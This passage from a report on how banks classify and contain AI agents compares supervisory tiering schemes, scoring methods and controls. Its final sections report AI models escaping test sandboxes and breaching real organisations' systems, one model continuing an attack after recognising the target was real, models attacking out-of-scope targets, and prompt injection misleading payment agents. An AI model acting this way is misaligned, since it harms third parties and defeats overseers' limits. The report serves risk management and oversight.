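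The tiers are also hard to apply to agents that the bank does not run. A customer may have a personal AI agent log in and make payments, and the bank cannot set the agent's purpose or instructions. The OCC distinguishes these external agents from those of the bank's own suppliers. Crowell & Moring advises banks to consider how they identify such agents, limit their transactions and revoke their access. Liability for disputed payments is unsettled. Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, may apply, but a customer who has given an agent access has not necessarily authorised every transfer it makes. In practice, a bank can classify the channel these agents use, because it controls that channel.

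### What other supervisors classify

Five other schemes take different approaches to the same problem. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, consulted on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23, on model risk, in September 2025. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles for model risk management in supervisory statement SS1/23. The European Union's AI Act covers the whole economy and lists high-risk uses. In February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which it produced with industry.

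| Scheme | What it classifies | Main factors | Legal force and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | An AI system in one use | Consequence, reversibility, impact, autonomy, permissions, data, explainability, provenance, interdependencies | Examiner resource with no enforceable standards; issued November 2026 |
| MAS guidelines | AI uses, systems or models | Impact, complexity, and how far the institution relies on the AI | Guidelines, not legislation; consultation draft of November 2025, which a final text may change |
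| OSFI Guideline E-23 | A model, including AI and machine-learning models | Size and importance of the portfolio, purpose, complexity, autonomy, data reliability, customer impact | Supervisory expectations; effective 1 May 2027 |
| PRA SS1/23 | A model | Materiality and complexity, including how explainable the model is | Supervisory expectations for banks with approval to use internal models for capital; effective since May 2024 |
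| EU AI Act | An AI system's intended purpose | Whether the purpose is on the Act's list, which includes individuals' creditworthiness and life and health insurance pricing | Binding law with fines; duties for listed uses deferred to 2 December 2027 |
| US financial-services framework | The institution | Its stage of AI adoption | Voluntary |

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

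A bank operating in several countries cannot infer a system's classification under one scheme from its classification under another. The hold-release agent falls within the OCC's critical tier, but it is not on the EU's list because it does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. A consumer credit score is on the EU's list even if the software is simple. Review by a human underwriter would not exempt it, because the Act always treats a listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk. In the United States, a traditional score of this kind is not generative AI and falls under the April guidance on models.

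The Canadian and British schemes have the same problem as the American guidance, because they classify a model and leave the bank to decide how to treat everything connected to it. But they define a model more broadly. OSFI explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and the PRA accepts that a model's output may be qualitative. The PRA's scheme can therefore cover a language model that writes a summary, but it is less useful for the tool that lifts the hold.

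Under the financial-services framework, an institution first works out how far it has adopted AI, and that stage determines which control objectives apply. This is useful for planning, because a bank with two pilot projects does not need all the controls of one that uses AI everywhere. It is much less useful for judging a particular system, because a small bank at an early stage could have a single agent that releases payments.

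More detailed classifications are not necessarily more binding either. The EU's classification is binding but only separates high-risk uses from all others. The OCC distinguishes four levels but does not enforce them. The OSFI and PRA documents fall between these in legal force, since they are not legislation but supervisors can hold banks to the expectations in them. For a bank under several of these regimes, the sensible course is to keep one record of the facts about each system and derive each authority's label from it.

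The table also shows that the OCC is unusual in giving less weight to the technology. MAS, OSFI and the PRA all count complexity as a factor, so in their view two models with the same business impact may deserve different treatment because of how they work internally. By complexity they mostly mean how hard a model is to understand and validate, not how much it can do. An old pricing model, for example, may be very complex but able to do nothing except pricing.

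### Consequence or capability

The OCC prefers to sort AI systems by their consequences, based on its comparison of a simple transaction agent with a sophisticated drafting tool. The comparison is sound, because only the simple agent can move money. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* connects this preference to the agency's technology-neutral approach, under which examiners evaluate an application's risks and do not restrict it merely because it uses a new technology. Starting from consequences is also practical, because a bank knows which accounts it has allowed its agent to reach but has no comparable way to measure a frontier model's abilities.

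The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, takes the opposite approach and recommends tiers based on capability in three areas: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Higher tiers represent greater potential risk and carry stricter standards. The institute compares the scheme to the five-tier US classification of drugs and to Anthropic's safety levels. The drug comparison offers only limited support, because US law also considers whether a drug has an accepted medical use. The proposal also covers AI in general, where a regulator may worry about what anyone could do with a powerful system, whereas a bank is classifying one deployment that it controls.

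The argument for capability is stronger when applied to that one deployment. To assess consequences, a bank lists what its agent might do wrong, naturally starting with what the agent has permission to do. For a simple agent, that list is nearly complete. A rules-based payment program can pay the wrong person or the wrong amount, but it will not discover a flaw in the payment software. A more capable model might do things the bank would not have listed, such as finding such a flaw, combining two harmless tools into a harmful one, or talking an employee into granting it more access.

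The two sides are compatible, because a bank can classify systems by consequence and still take into account how capability affects what the consequences could be. The actions a system could take include all those the bank permits and possibly others, such as those it could reach by getting round a restriction. The worst outcome of the actions it could take is therefore at least as bad as the worst outcome of the permitted ones. A more capable model may be able to take more actions under the same permissions, so a bank that considers only permitted actions will underestimate the risk of a capable system.

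The OCC's wording does not rule this out. The agency refers to an agent's "failure or misuse", which is broad enough to include actions outside the agent's permissions, and it says only that classification "may" be based on consequences rather than sophistication. AIGI (2025), from an AI governance initiative at Oxford University, suggests a similar combination when it describes tiers based on the expected harm a system might cause. Expected harm depends on both the likelihood and severity of each outcome, so a model's abilities matter wherever they make a bad outcome more likely. AIGI would go further than the OCC by tying specific mitigations to each tier.

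The case for sorting systems by capability relies mostly on inference about how often capable agents exceed their permissions inside banks. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra can escape from a hardened browser. But experts directed that work, so the tests don't show how often an agent reviewing card payments would attempt anything similar. The result justifies examining the possibility for each system, but not putting every system built on Astra in the highest-risk tier.

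A workable compromise is to let capability raise a tier but never lower it. The bank first sets a tier based on the system's permitted actions. It then considers whether the base model's abilities could plausibly let the system take other actions. If so, the bank reassesses the system with those actions included and keeps the higher-risk result. The one-way rule follows from the relation between P and R, since adding possible actions cannot make the worst outcome milder. None of the supervisors in the comparison prescribes this procedure, so a bank that adopts it should present it as its own policy.

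The rule handles the OCC's example well. The simple transaction agent starts in a high-risk tier because it moves money, and its simplicity cannot lower its tier. The drafting model starts in a low-risk tier and stays there if it has no tools, no network access and a person who reads what it writes, because it then has few ways to use its abilities. The rule would fail if it raised a tier automatically whenever a developer announced a threshold. Every tool built on a leading model would move up, including one that answers staff questions about holiday allowances, and the tiers would soon stop separating dangerous uses from harmless ones.

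The rule is most useful for tools such as coding assistants. Suppose two assistants have the same permissions, and each can run code in a test area that shares a network with live systems. One uses an older model with little skill at finding vulnerabilities, and the other uses a model whose developer rates its cyber abilities as critical. Permissions alone would put both in the same tier. With the second input, the bank would consider whether the stronger model could get from the test area to the live systems, and might move that assistant from Tier 3 to Tier 2, or to Tier 1 if the live systems handle payments. The bank could also separate the networks and keep the assistant in Tier 3, which may well be cheaper.

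A developer's capability thresholds can prompt this second look. The most obvious trigger is a high cyber rating for an agent that runs code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a finding on manipulation might matter for an agent that talks to customers.

Supporters of capability tiers could fairly reply that the bank still has to imagine the route, so it can miss actions that nobody foresaw. The second input reduces this problem. A bank can ask penetration testers to look for routes and can treat an unexplained success in testing as a reason to raise the tier, but it cannot prove that its list of routes is complete.

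OpenAI reports that Astra resists hostile instructions better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. If choosing Astra may raise a system's tier but choosing Sol never does, the rule also gives a manager who wants quick approval a reason to pick the model that is easier to trick. The bank can avoid this by giving credit for reliability separately, when it estimates how likely each failure is, and by comparing the two models in the actual job before it chooses.

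The second input does not change the hold-release agent's tier, because the agent is already in Tier 1, the highest-risk tier. The choice between Sol and Astra still matters for confining the agent, so the bank needs to use the capability finding when it designs the agent's permissions and isolation.

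## Scoring one system by likelihood, severity, reversibility and reach

The OCC lists factors for examiners to weigh but gives no formula for combining them. A bank that wants two assessors to reach the same tier from the same facts therefore needs its own method. Two publications from summer 2026 propose methods. The TrustX Agent Risk Classification (ARC) framework uses questionnaire answers to assign one of three tiers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) multiplies the likelihood of a harmful action by its severity and reach, which can give a result in dollars.

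### What an assessor enters into ARC

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) describe a way to classify agents that an organisation builds for itself in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. They work at the Responsible AI Institute, which is developing TrustX in three parts. According to the institute's *Agentic AI Readiness Checklist for Enterprise Teams*, ARC sets the tier, and of the other two parts, one covers controls and their evidence and the other covers the continuing measurement of risk. A bank should write ARC's full name in its records, because Khoo, Foo and Lee use the same initials for Agentic Risk & Capability, a separate framework from Singapore.

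The assessor begins with the system's name, identifier, industry, main region and type. ARC has seven types: autonomous agents, coding assistants, decision-support systems, physical agents such as vehicles, knowledge assistants, tool-using agents and transaction agents. For every type except coding assistants, the assessor ticks which of six properties the system has. A system has minimal agency if it pursues a goal, receives information about its environment and can affect that environment. It counts as fully agentic if it also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a stopping condition. This checklist helps the assessor understand the system but does not affect the tier.

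The autonomy level affects the tier. ARC has five levels, named after the role left to the human user. An operator (level 1) directs every action, and a collaborator (level 2) shares the planning and the work. A consultant (level 3) gives expertise and preferences to an agent that takes the lead. An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only in specified risky situations, and an observer (level 5) can only watch. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium, and level 5 as high.

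Most of the assessment consists of scoring the system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* sorts these into four groups: how independently the system decides; what it may do and how widely; how long it persists and what it controls; and which data it may use and how confidential they are.

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
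| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts and a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | A business function | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps, where one error can cause others | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises only | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions in full |
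| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or third parties |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
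| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the firm's most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Builds up across sessions or through inference |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external routes |

Two rows here cover reach, meaning everything a failing system can affect before someone stops it. "System reach" is about the systems an agent connects to, and "blast radius" is about how many people a failure would harm.

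Finally, the assessor considers seven more risk factors: personal information, financial transactions, credit decisions, regulated data, coordination among agents, real-time decisions and links to external systems. These affect which controls ARC recommends but do not change the tier.

### From twelve scores to three tiers

ARC averages the scores over the dimensions that apply to the system, so irrelevant dimensions do not distort the result. It also keeps the highest single score. ARC's numbering runs opposite to the OCC's, in which Tier 1 is the highest risk.

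| ARC tier | Condition | Example controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: Low (lowest-risk) | Every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Standard: documentation, basic human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop practices, audit logs |
| Tier 2: Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Enhanced: boundaries on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
| Tier 3: High (highest-risk) | Any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5 | Rigorous: third-party validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting, possibly board approval before deployment |

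The average never separates Low from Medium under Liu and colleagues' published rules, although they say they keep it for that purpose. It can reach 1.5 only if some dimension scores at least 2, and that score already takes the system out of Low. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 can also raise a "borderline" system to Medium, though the paper does not define "borderline". The tier depends on the highest score and the autonomy level, so a bank could drop the average without changing any classification. The average does still show whether risk is spread across the dimensions or concentrated in one or two.

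The control lists are short and give only examples. Liu and colleagues do not explain how enhanced monitoring differs from continuous monitoring, or state outright that a higher tier includes the controls of the tiers below it. The controls are presumably cumulative, since few banks would want a kill switch on a medium-risk agent but not on a high-risk one.

A group of agents gets the highest tier of any member, because an error in a high-risk agent can spread to the others. Users should also reassess a system when its capabilities, tools or setting change. Saxena describes payment agents that started by flagging anomalies for a person to act on. Banks then relaxed the confirmation steps, raised the autonomy limits and connected more tools, each time for a sensible reason, until the agents had far more authority than anyone had reviewed. Her account comes from conversations with unnamed banks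 and payment networks, so it does not show how common the problem is.

### The coding-assistant extension

Coding assistants get a longer questionnaire because other people run the code they produce and they often have direct access to systems. Instead of the six-property checklist, the assessor marks which of 20 capabilities the assistant has, including code completion, test generation, security scanning, database queries and dependency management. These answers inform the assessor's later choices but do not count toward the score, so an assistant with all 20 capabilities can be in the same tier as one with three.

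The assessor also picks one of four deployment models as a check on the autonomy level. Neither the deployment model nor the autonomy level enters the score. Model 1 only suggests code, and Liu and colleagues expect it to fall in ARC's Low tier. They expect Medium for Model 2, which can change files with approval, and Medium or High for Model 3, which runs workflows of 30 minutes or more and may skip approvals. They expect High for Model 4, which has access to production, cloud or regulated systems.

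A list of 20 risk factors replaces the seven general ones, while the twelve dimensions stay the same. Five factors concern the software supply chain, such as invented package names that an attacker could register. Ten concern manipulation of the assistant, for example through invisible characters in a configuration file. The other five concern excessive access, including leaks of passwords or keys and modes that bypass permission requests.

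The extension is slightly inconsistent with its own worked example. Liu and colleagues score a Model 1 autocomplete tool, which should be Low. It gets a 2 for persistence, because it remembers the session, and a 2 for data sensitivity, because it may see confidential source code, which makes it Medium. A bank that used the deployment model as a shortcut would give this tool a lower-risk tier than the full scoring does.

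### ARC's example scores and the missing tests

Liu and colleagues score one typical system of each type and say the scores are illustrative. Four types score High and three score Medium. None scores Low, not even the autocomplete tool, which changes nothing until a programmer accepts its suggestion.

The transaction agent's score is hard to defend. Such agents execute payments, purchases and claims, but the example gives the agent 1 for action authority, a score the rubric reserves for systems that read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which alone would make the agent High. The example also treats the agent's actions as fully reversible. Its scores average 1.25, so it is rated Medium, while a decision-support system that moves no money is rated High because it reads regulated data. The OCC's comparison of a simple transaction agent with a drafting tool would suggest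 roughly the reverse. Liu and colleagues add that Medium is arguably the lowest level for any customer-facing transaction agent, partly because of US guidance on model risk. That reason is weak because SR 11-7 is no longer in force and SR 26-2 excludes agents.

The hypothetical bank would have a different problem, because two of its systems would share a tier even though their individual scores would differ. Its hold-release agent reads customer files, which are regulated data, and lifts holds on payments, so it is High on at least one dimension and probably two. The tool that only drafts summaries reads the same files, so it is High as well.

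Nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether ARC's tiers match the harm that systems later cause, or of whether different assessors assign a system the same tier. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a primary limitation. They report that members of their community stress-tested the list of coding capabilities, but they give no results, and that list does not affect the tier.

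Some evidence may come from the Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance*, a programme launched in June 2026. U.S. Bank and NatWest Group are contributing use cases, and the institute plans a controlled environment where banks can test agents before production. It has announced the programme's aims and members but no test results. The institute licenses the scoring logic openly, so outsiders could also test it.

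A bank could measure agreement between assessors at little expense by asking several of them to score the same dozen agents separately. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) includes a similar small study of a different classification, which covers security risks to agents. Twenty volunteers with backgrounds in AI and security sorted 11 scenarios without seeing the intended answers, and the majority chose the intended category every time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.904 for the routes by which a risk enters and 0.723 for its effects. In a bank's study, assessors would probably disagree about action authority, judging by the transaction example.

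### Expected harm, by analogy with a loan

Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board. They describe their paper, dated 22 August 2026, as preliminary, and the views in it are theirs alone. They chose its parameters to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from any real deployment.

They start from a formula that lenders already use. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the exposure lost after a default, times the exposure at that moment. If a borrower owes $100,000, has a 2% chance of defaulting and would leave 40% unpaid, the expected loss is $800. The version for agents has the same form:

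expected harm ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

PHA, the probability of harmful action, takes the place of the probability of default. It depends on h, the chance that one consequential step does harm, and on T, the number of such steps the agent takes before a human check:

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T

The term (1 − h)^T is the chance that every step is harmless. With an h of 0.4% and 12 steps, PHA is about 4.7%. With 24 steps it is about 9.2%, so doubling an agent's autonomy almost doubles the risk when h is small.

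Severity given harm (SGH) is the magnitude of the harm times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the recoverable share. The formula accounts for reversibility through ψ, which Nagaraj and Lee calculate as the probability that the bank detects the action in time multiplied by the probability that it can then repair the damage. A bank that detects half its bad payments in time and recovers 40% of those has a ψ of 20%. If nobody can undo an action, ψ is zero, however quickly the bank detects it.

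BR, or blast radius, measures reach as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that the action can affect. Nagaraj and Lee count what an agent could reach under attack, which may be more than it touches on a normal day, because an attacker can activate permissions the agent rarely uses. Banks make a similar adjustment for undrawn credit lines. The units of BR also have to be compatible with those of the magnitude. If the magnitude is a loss per payment, BR has to be a number of payments, because entering dollars in both places would count the money twice.

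The formula scores one kind of harm at a time. Nagaraj and Lee keep financial loss, data exposure and compliance breaches separate because they see no defensible way to convert, for example, a leaked customer record into a dollar amount. A payment agent with access to customer files therefore needs at least two scores, one for financial loss and one for data exposure.

### A payment agent and a memo drafter

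The figures in this example are invented. They treat each action as a single step, so the error rate is also the PHA.

| | Payment agent | Memo drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 10,000 actions | 1 in 100 actions |
| Loss per affected item | $50,000 | $200 |
| Recoverable share | 20% | 50% |
| Reach before someone stops it | 40 payments | 1 document |
| Expected harm per action | $160 | $1 |

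When the payment agent errs, it makes 40 bad payments of $50,000 each, a total of $2 million. The bank recovers $400,000 and loses $1.6 million. Because this happens once in 10,000 actions, the expected harm is $160 per action. An error by the memo drafter costs the bank $100 after recovery and happens once in 100 actions, so the expected harm is $1 per action. The drafter errs 100 times as often as the payment agent, but its expected harm per action is 1/160 as large.

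If the bank can stop the payment agent after four bad payments instead of 40, the expected harm falls to $16. Halving the error rate while leaving the reach at 40 lowers it only to $80. A tenfold cut in the error rate would also give $16, but that rate depends largely on a base model that another company trained. The bank can limit how many payments its agent makes before a check.

A per-action figure also has to be read alongside the volume of work. At 250 payments a day, the agent would have an incident every 40 days on average, each costing $1.6 million. Cutting the reach to four would reduce the cost of each incident to $160,000 but would not change how often incidents occur.

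Nagaraj and Lee make the same comparison without numbers. They place an agent that books irreversible external payments with little review in a different risk tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same base model. They propose autonomy, reversibility and reach as the axes, and let the bank set the boundaries between tiers.

ARC would class the payment agent as High both before and after the cut in reach, because the agent can still execute transactions. That rating is a reasonable guide to how much scrutiny the permission deserves, but a manager can't use it to tell whether the new limit was worth having. A manager can tell that from the expected-harm figure, provided its inputs are roughly right.

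### Where the numbers mislead

An average can hide a high score on one dimension. For example, an agent that scores 1 on eleven of ARC's dimensions and 3 on reversibility has an average of 1.17. A method that used only averages, with a cut-off at 1.5, would put this agent in the lowest-risk tier even though nobody can undo its actions. ARC avoids this by using the highest score.

Expected harm is an average, so it can obscure the risk of a rare, severe loss. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of an irreversible $100 million loss has an expected harm of $100 per action, less than the payment agent's $160. A bank might survive the payment agent's incidents for years but fail after a single $100 million loss. Nagaraj and Lee therefore treat expected harm as the part a bank can budget for, and use extreme outcomes to decide how much containment an agent needs. In their simulation of 500,000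 sessions, financial harm averaged $1,775 per session, but the 99.9th percentile was $373,084. They also argue that, under certain assumptions, only preventive controls work against irreversible harm.

In the simulation, even with heavy human review, each session had about a 0.066% chance of an irreversible catastrophic action. At a million sessions a year, that would mean about 660 such actions annually.

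The formula also underestimates the expected loss if a bank multiplies separate averages for each factor, because an attack can make a harmful action more likely, suppress its detection and widen the agent's access at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee assume that an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial step from 0.4% to 18%, which over 12 steps raises PHA from 4.7% to about 91%. They also assume that it cuts the recoverable share from 85% to 25% and multiplies reach by 2.5. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, less than half the true $1,775. Attacks occur in 3% of the simulated sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. A bank can correct much of this error by estimating harm separately for normal use and for an attack, then weighting the two results by how often it expects each.

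That still requires error rates, which nobody has measured for most agents. Suppose the payment agent makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent tests. The bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and at that rate the expected harm would be $4,800 per action. It would need about 30,000 tests without an error to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The tests would also have to resemble live use, in which attackers look for inputs that testers missed. Nagaraj and Lee do not claim to have solved this problem. Harmful actions are rare, conditions change, and competent attackers try to act in ways that past frequencies don't predict.

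A single figure is falsely precise when the inputs are this uncertain. If the payment agent's error rate lies between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000, the recoverable share between zero and 40%, and the number of bad payments between 10 and 100, its expected harm is anywhere from $6 to $2,500. The memo drafter would probably still look safer, but the bank could not say how much safer. Reporting the range shows the people who approve the system how uncertain the estimate is and which input most needs better evidence.

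The decimals in ARC's averages are even less meaningful. Its scores are ranks, so a 3 is not three times the risk of a 1. The average also gives a move from session memory to long-term memory the same weight as a move from partly reversible to irreversible. Ranking two agents on averages of 1.92 and 2.08 would be a mistake.

### Minimum tiers

A bank can guard against several of these errors with a minimum-tier rule, which sets the least strict tier allowed for a system with a given property. The bank scores the system as usual, then applies the stricter of the scored tier and the minimum. ARC has two such rules, which make a system High if any dimension scores 3 or if its autonomy level is 5, whatever else the assessor enters.

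Nagaraj and Lee give a theoretical reason for minimum tiers. If a forbidden outcome only adds a large penalty to a total, a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. A hard limit prevents this trade-off. A minimum tier is weaker than a ban, but it similarly prevents good scores on memory or data egress from compensating for an irreversible payment.

It is hard to choose which properties should trigger the rule. ARC gives all twelve dimensions the same power, so long-term memory alone puts a system in the same tier as authority to execute payments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this is too restrictive, citing voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which improved clinical efficiency despite its high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early scrutiny helps a product last. Their reply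 is convincing for irreversible actions, but less so for data sensitivity in a bank. So many useful bank tools read customer records that the High tier would soon contain most of the inventory, and third-party validators would spend their time reviewing tools that write summaries.

A bank could set minimum tiers only for a few properties directly connected to serious loss. It could, for example, place a system in its highest-risk tier if a single incident could cause an unrecoverable loss of more than $1 million, and in at least the second-highest if the system can execute transactions without approval. These thresholds are invented, and the OCC's framework neither requires nor rules out such a scheme. The payment agent would start in the highest-risk tier because one incident costs $1.6 million. If its reach were cut to four payments, an incident would cost $160,000 and the minimum would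 drop by one tier, as long as the agent could not bypass the new limit.

Such a rule needs only the size of the loss and how far it can spread, not an error rate, so it is most useful for agents with no track record. The threshold should apply to the whole incident, because a limit on each payment would encourage a business unit to split one large transfer into many small ones. The bank could also require a measured error rate before a low expected-harm figure can reduce a system's tier.

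## Limiting what a system can reach and do

A limit reduces an agent's expected harm only if the agent cannot get around it. A bank can instruct an agent to "never release a payment above $500", and the agent will usually comply, but a fraudster's email may persuade it to make an exception. If the payment system itself rejects any larger payment from that agent, the payment fails even if the email persuades the agent. Only the second limit is a preventive control, because it makes the action impossible for the agent.

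Much of what banks have said publicly about such controls comes from JPMorgan Chase. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The response lists the practices the bank is adapting for agents. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from the Canadian supervisor OSFI, offers several measures institutions "can consider". Neither document says much about how the controls fail, and nobody appears to have published failure rates for them inside banks. JPMorgan Chase concedes that many practices for governing agents are "nascent". It also asks the FSB not to require any specific technical control, a reasonable request that also serves the bank's interests.

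### Identity, permissions and tools

An agent with a separate identity logs in as itself, not as the employee who started it. It therefore doesn't inherit all of the employee's access, and the bank can revoke the agent's access without locking anyone out. Other limits depend on this separation. For example, a payment system cannot apply an agent's $500 limit if it receives only an analyst's login. JPMorgan Chase wants to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software, and to know which person, service or other agent invoked it. Teams tend to undermine this control for convenience, by giving several agents one shared account or leaving an account active after a project ends. When agents share an account, the logs show that an agent released a payment but not which one.

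Customers' own agents create the same difficulty from outside, since an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer. JPMorgan Chase has decided to keep these agents away from accounts. Chief executive Jamie Dimon said on 13 October that unrestricted access would expose clients and the bank to unacceptable risks, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026). He reportedly said the bank would not admit just any outside agent, which may leave room for approved ones.

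Under least privilege, an agent has only the permissions that its approved job requires. *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan* (Blake, 2026), a trade-site article that relies partly on reported internal messages, describes one version. JPMorgan Chase's Devspace system runs coding agents on Amazon's cloud in a container, a closed-off software environment. It grants permissions for one task at a time and logs their use. In earlier pilots, developers had run Claude from their own desktops with broader access. If hostile instructions take over an agent in Devspace, the damage should be limited to what that session could access, provided the agent can't break out of the container.

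Least privilege does not stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. The hypothetical bank's hold-release agent must be able to lift holds on card payments, so a fraudster who deceives it can get a hold lifted without any extra access. Steptoe reports that the OCC is particularly concerned about prompt injection where agents hold sensitive information or can execute transactions. Permissions can also be broader than the job requires. If an old payment system offers only a general right to edit payments, an agent that has to lift a hold may also be able to change the payee. Permissions also accumulate, as in the payment agents Saxena described.

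An approved tool list names the functions that an agent may call and blocks all others. The list is easy to enforce, but even a short one can permit thousands of different actions, because a command line, a web browser or a tool that runs any database query counts as a single entry. A supplier may also change what a tool does after the bank has approved it. For agents with more autonomy or risk, JPMorgan Chase suggests checking each action when the agent attempts it, without assuming that retrieved content, tool outputs or other agents are trustworthy. These checks catch more than a list does, but they need precise rules. Software can check whether a payment belongs to the agent's current case, but it cannot easily decide whether an action is "within the approved purpose".

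### Data and transaction limits

A data boundary fixes which records an agent may read and where it may put their contents. The hold-release agent might see only the file of the customer whose payment it is reviewing, so that a leak exposes one customer per case. Internal search is a weak point because, if a bank builds a single index with an administrator's rights, an agent may retrieve passages that the employee asking the question is not allowed to open. An agent with long-term memory can also carry details from one customer's case into another's. JPMorgan Chase suggests looking for agents that read customer records more widely than their task requires. This can reveal a loose boundary, but only after the agent has read the records.

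Limits on transaction size and rate cap the loss even if the agent's judgement is wrong every time. If the hold-release agent can release at most 20 payments a day, each of up to $500, it can lose no more than $10,000 a day. That figure depends on the payment system counting all the releases together. If the bank runs five copies of the agent, each with its own allowance, the maximum is $50,000. Limits also delay genuine payments once the agent has used up its allowance, so managers will want to raise the limits on busy days, when wrong releases are hardest to notice.

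### Networks and test environments

Network segmentation divides a bank's systems into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that an intruder or a malfunctioning agent in one zone cannot move freely into the next. OSFI suggests using it to limit the effects of a compromise when a bank cannot fix a flaw immediately. It often fails because of exceptions, such as a forgotten connection or an administrator's account that works in several zones.

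A recent government test is a reason not to rely on segmentation alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AISI built with separate corporate, management and research sections. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra started with network access but no login credentials, and took control of the research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

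The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and no security team was watching. A misconfigured router also gave them easier access to internal services than intended. The misconfiguration makes the result a less reliable measure of the models, but it is a realistic example of how segmentation fails. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, cautioned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. A bank can still expect segmentation to slow an intruder and give its defenders time to respond.

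A bank can restrict outbound access by blocking connections from its systems to the outside world. An agent with no internet connection cannot send customer files out, pick up hostile instructions from a web page or attack another company. After the test, the NCSC advised removing internet access from systems that do not need it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But many agents need some outside access, and data can still leave through an approved destination such as an email service.

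An isolated test environment lets a bank see what an agent does before the agent can affect customers. Banks weaken the isolation when they copy in real customer records or live passwords to make the tests realistic. The isolation also fails when everyone assumes a connection is closed and nobody checks, as happened in one of the two cases AI developers disclosed in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incidents

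On 21 July, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests*, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

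In the most serious of these incidents, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, code that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time of its announcement, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, when they did, and set no limits on where they could search. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the misconfiguration went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have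 helped. It plans to monitor its tests more continuously and examine its vendors more rigorously.

Anthropic emphasises that its models used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the difference matters to a bank because the two failures need different remedies. A bank can find an open connection by testing, but it needs a second barrier that does not depend on the same software to protect against an unknown flaw. A bank also should not count on the model to notice that isolation has failed. One of the older models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The newest one stopped, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

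The models in these tests were told to break into something, and they ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how an agent that reviews card payments would behave, and much stronger evidence about a cyber model that a bank has told to attack its own software. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in simulations with its cyber safeguards switched off. It completed attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Yet Astra was less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's own tests, so a bank cannot assume that a model that respects its limits in one kind of work will respect them in another.

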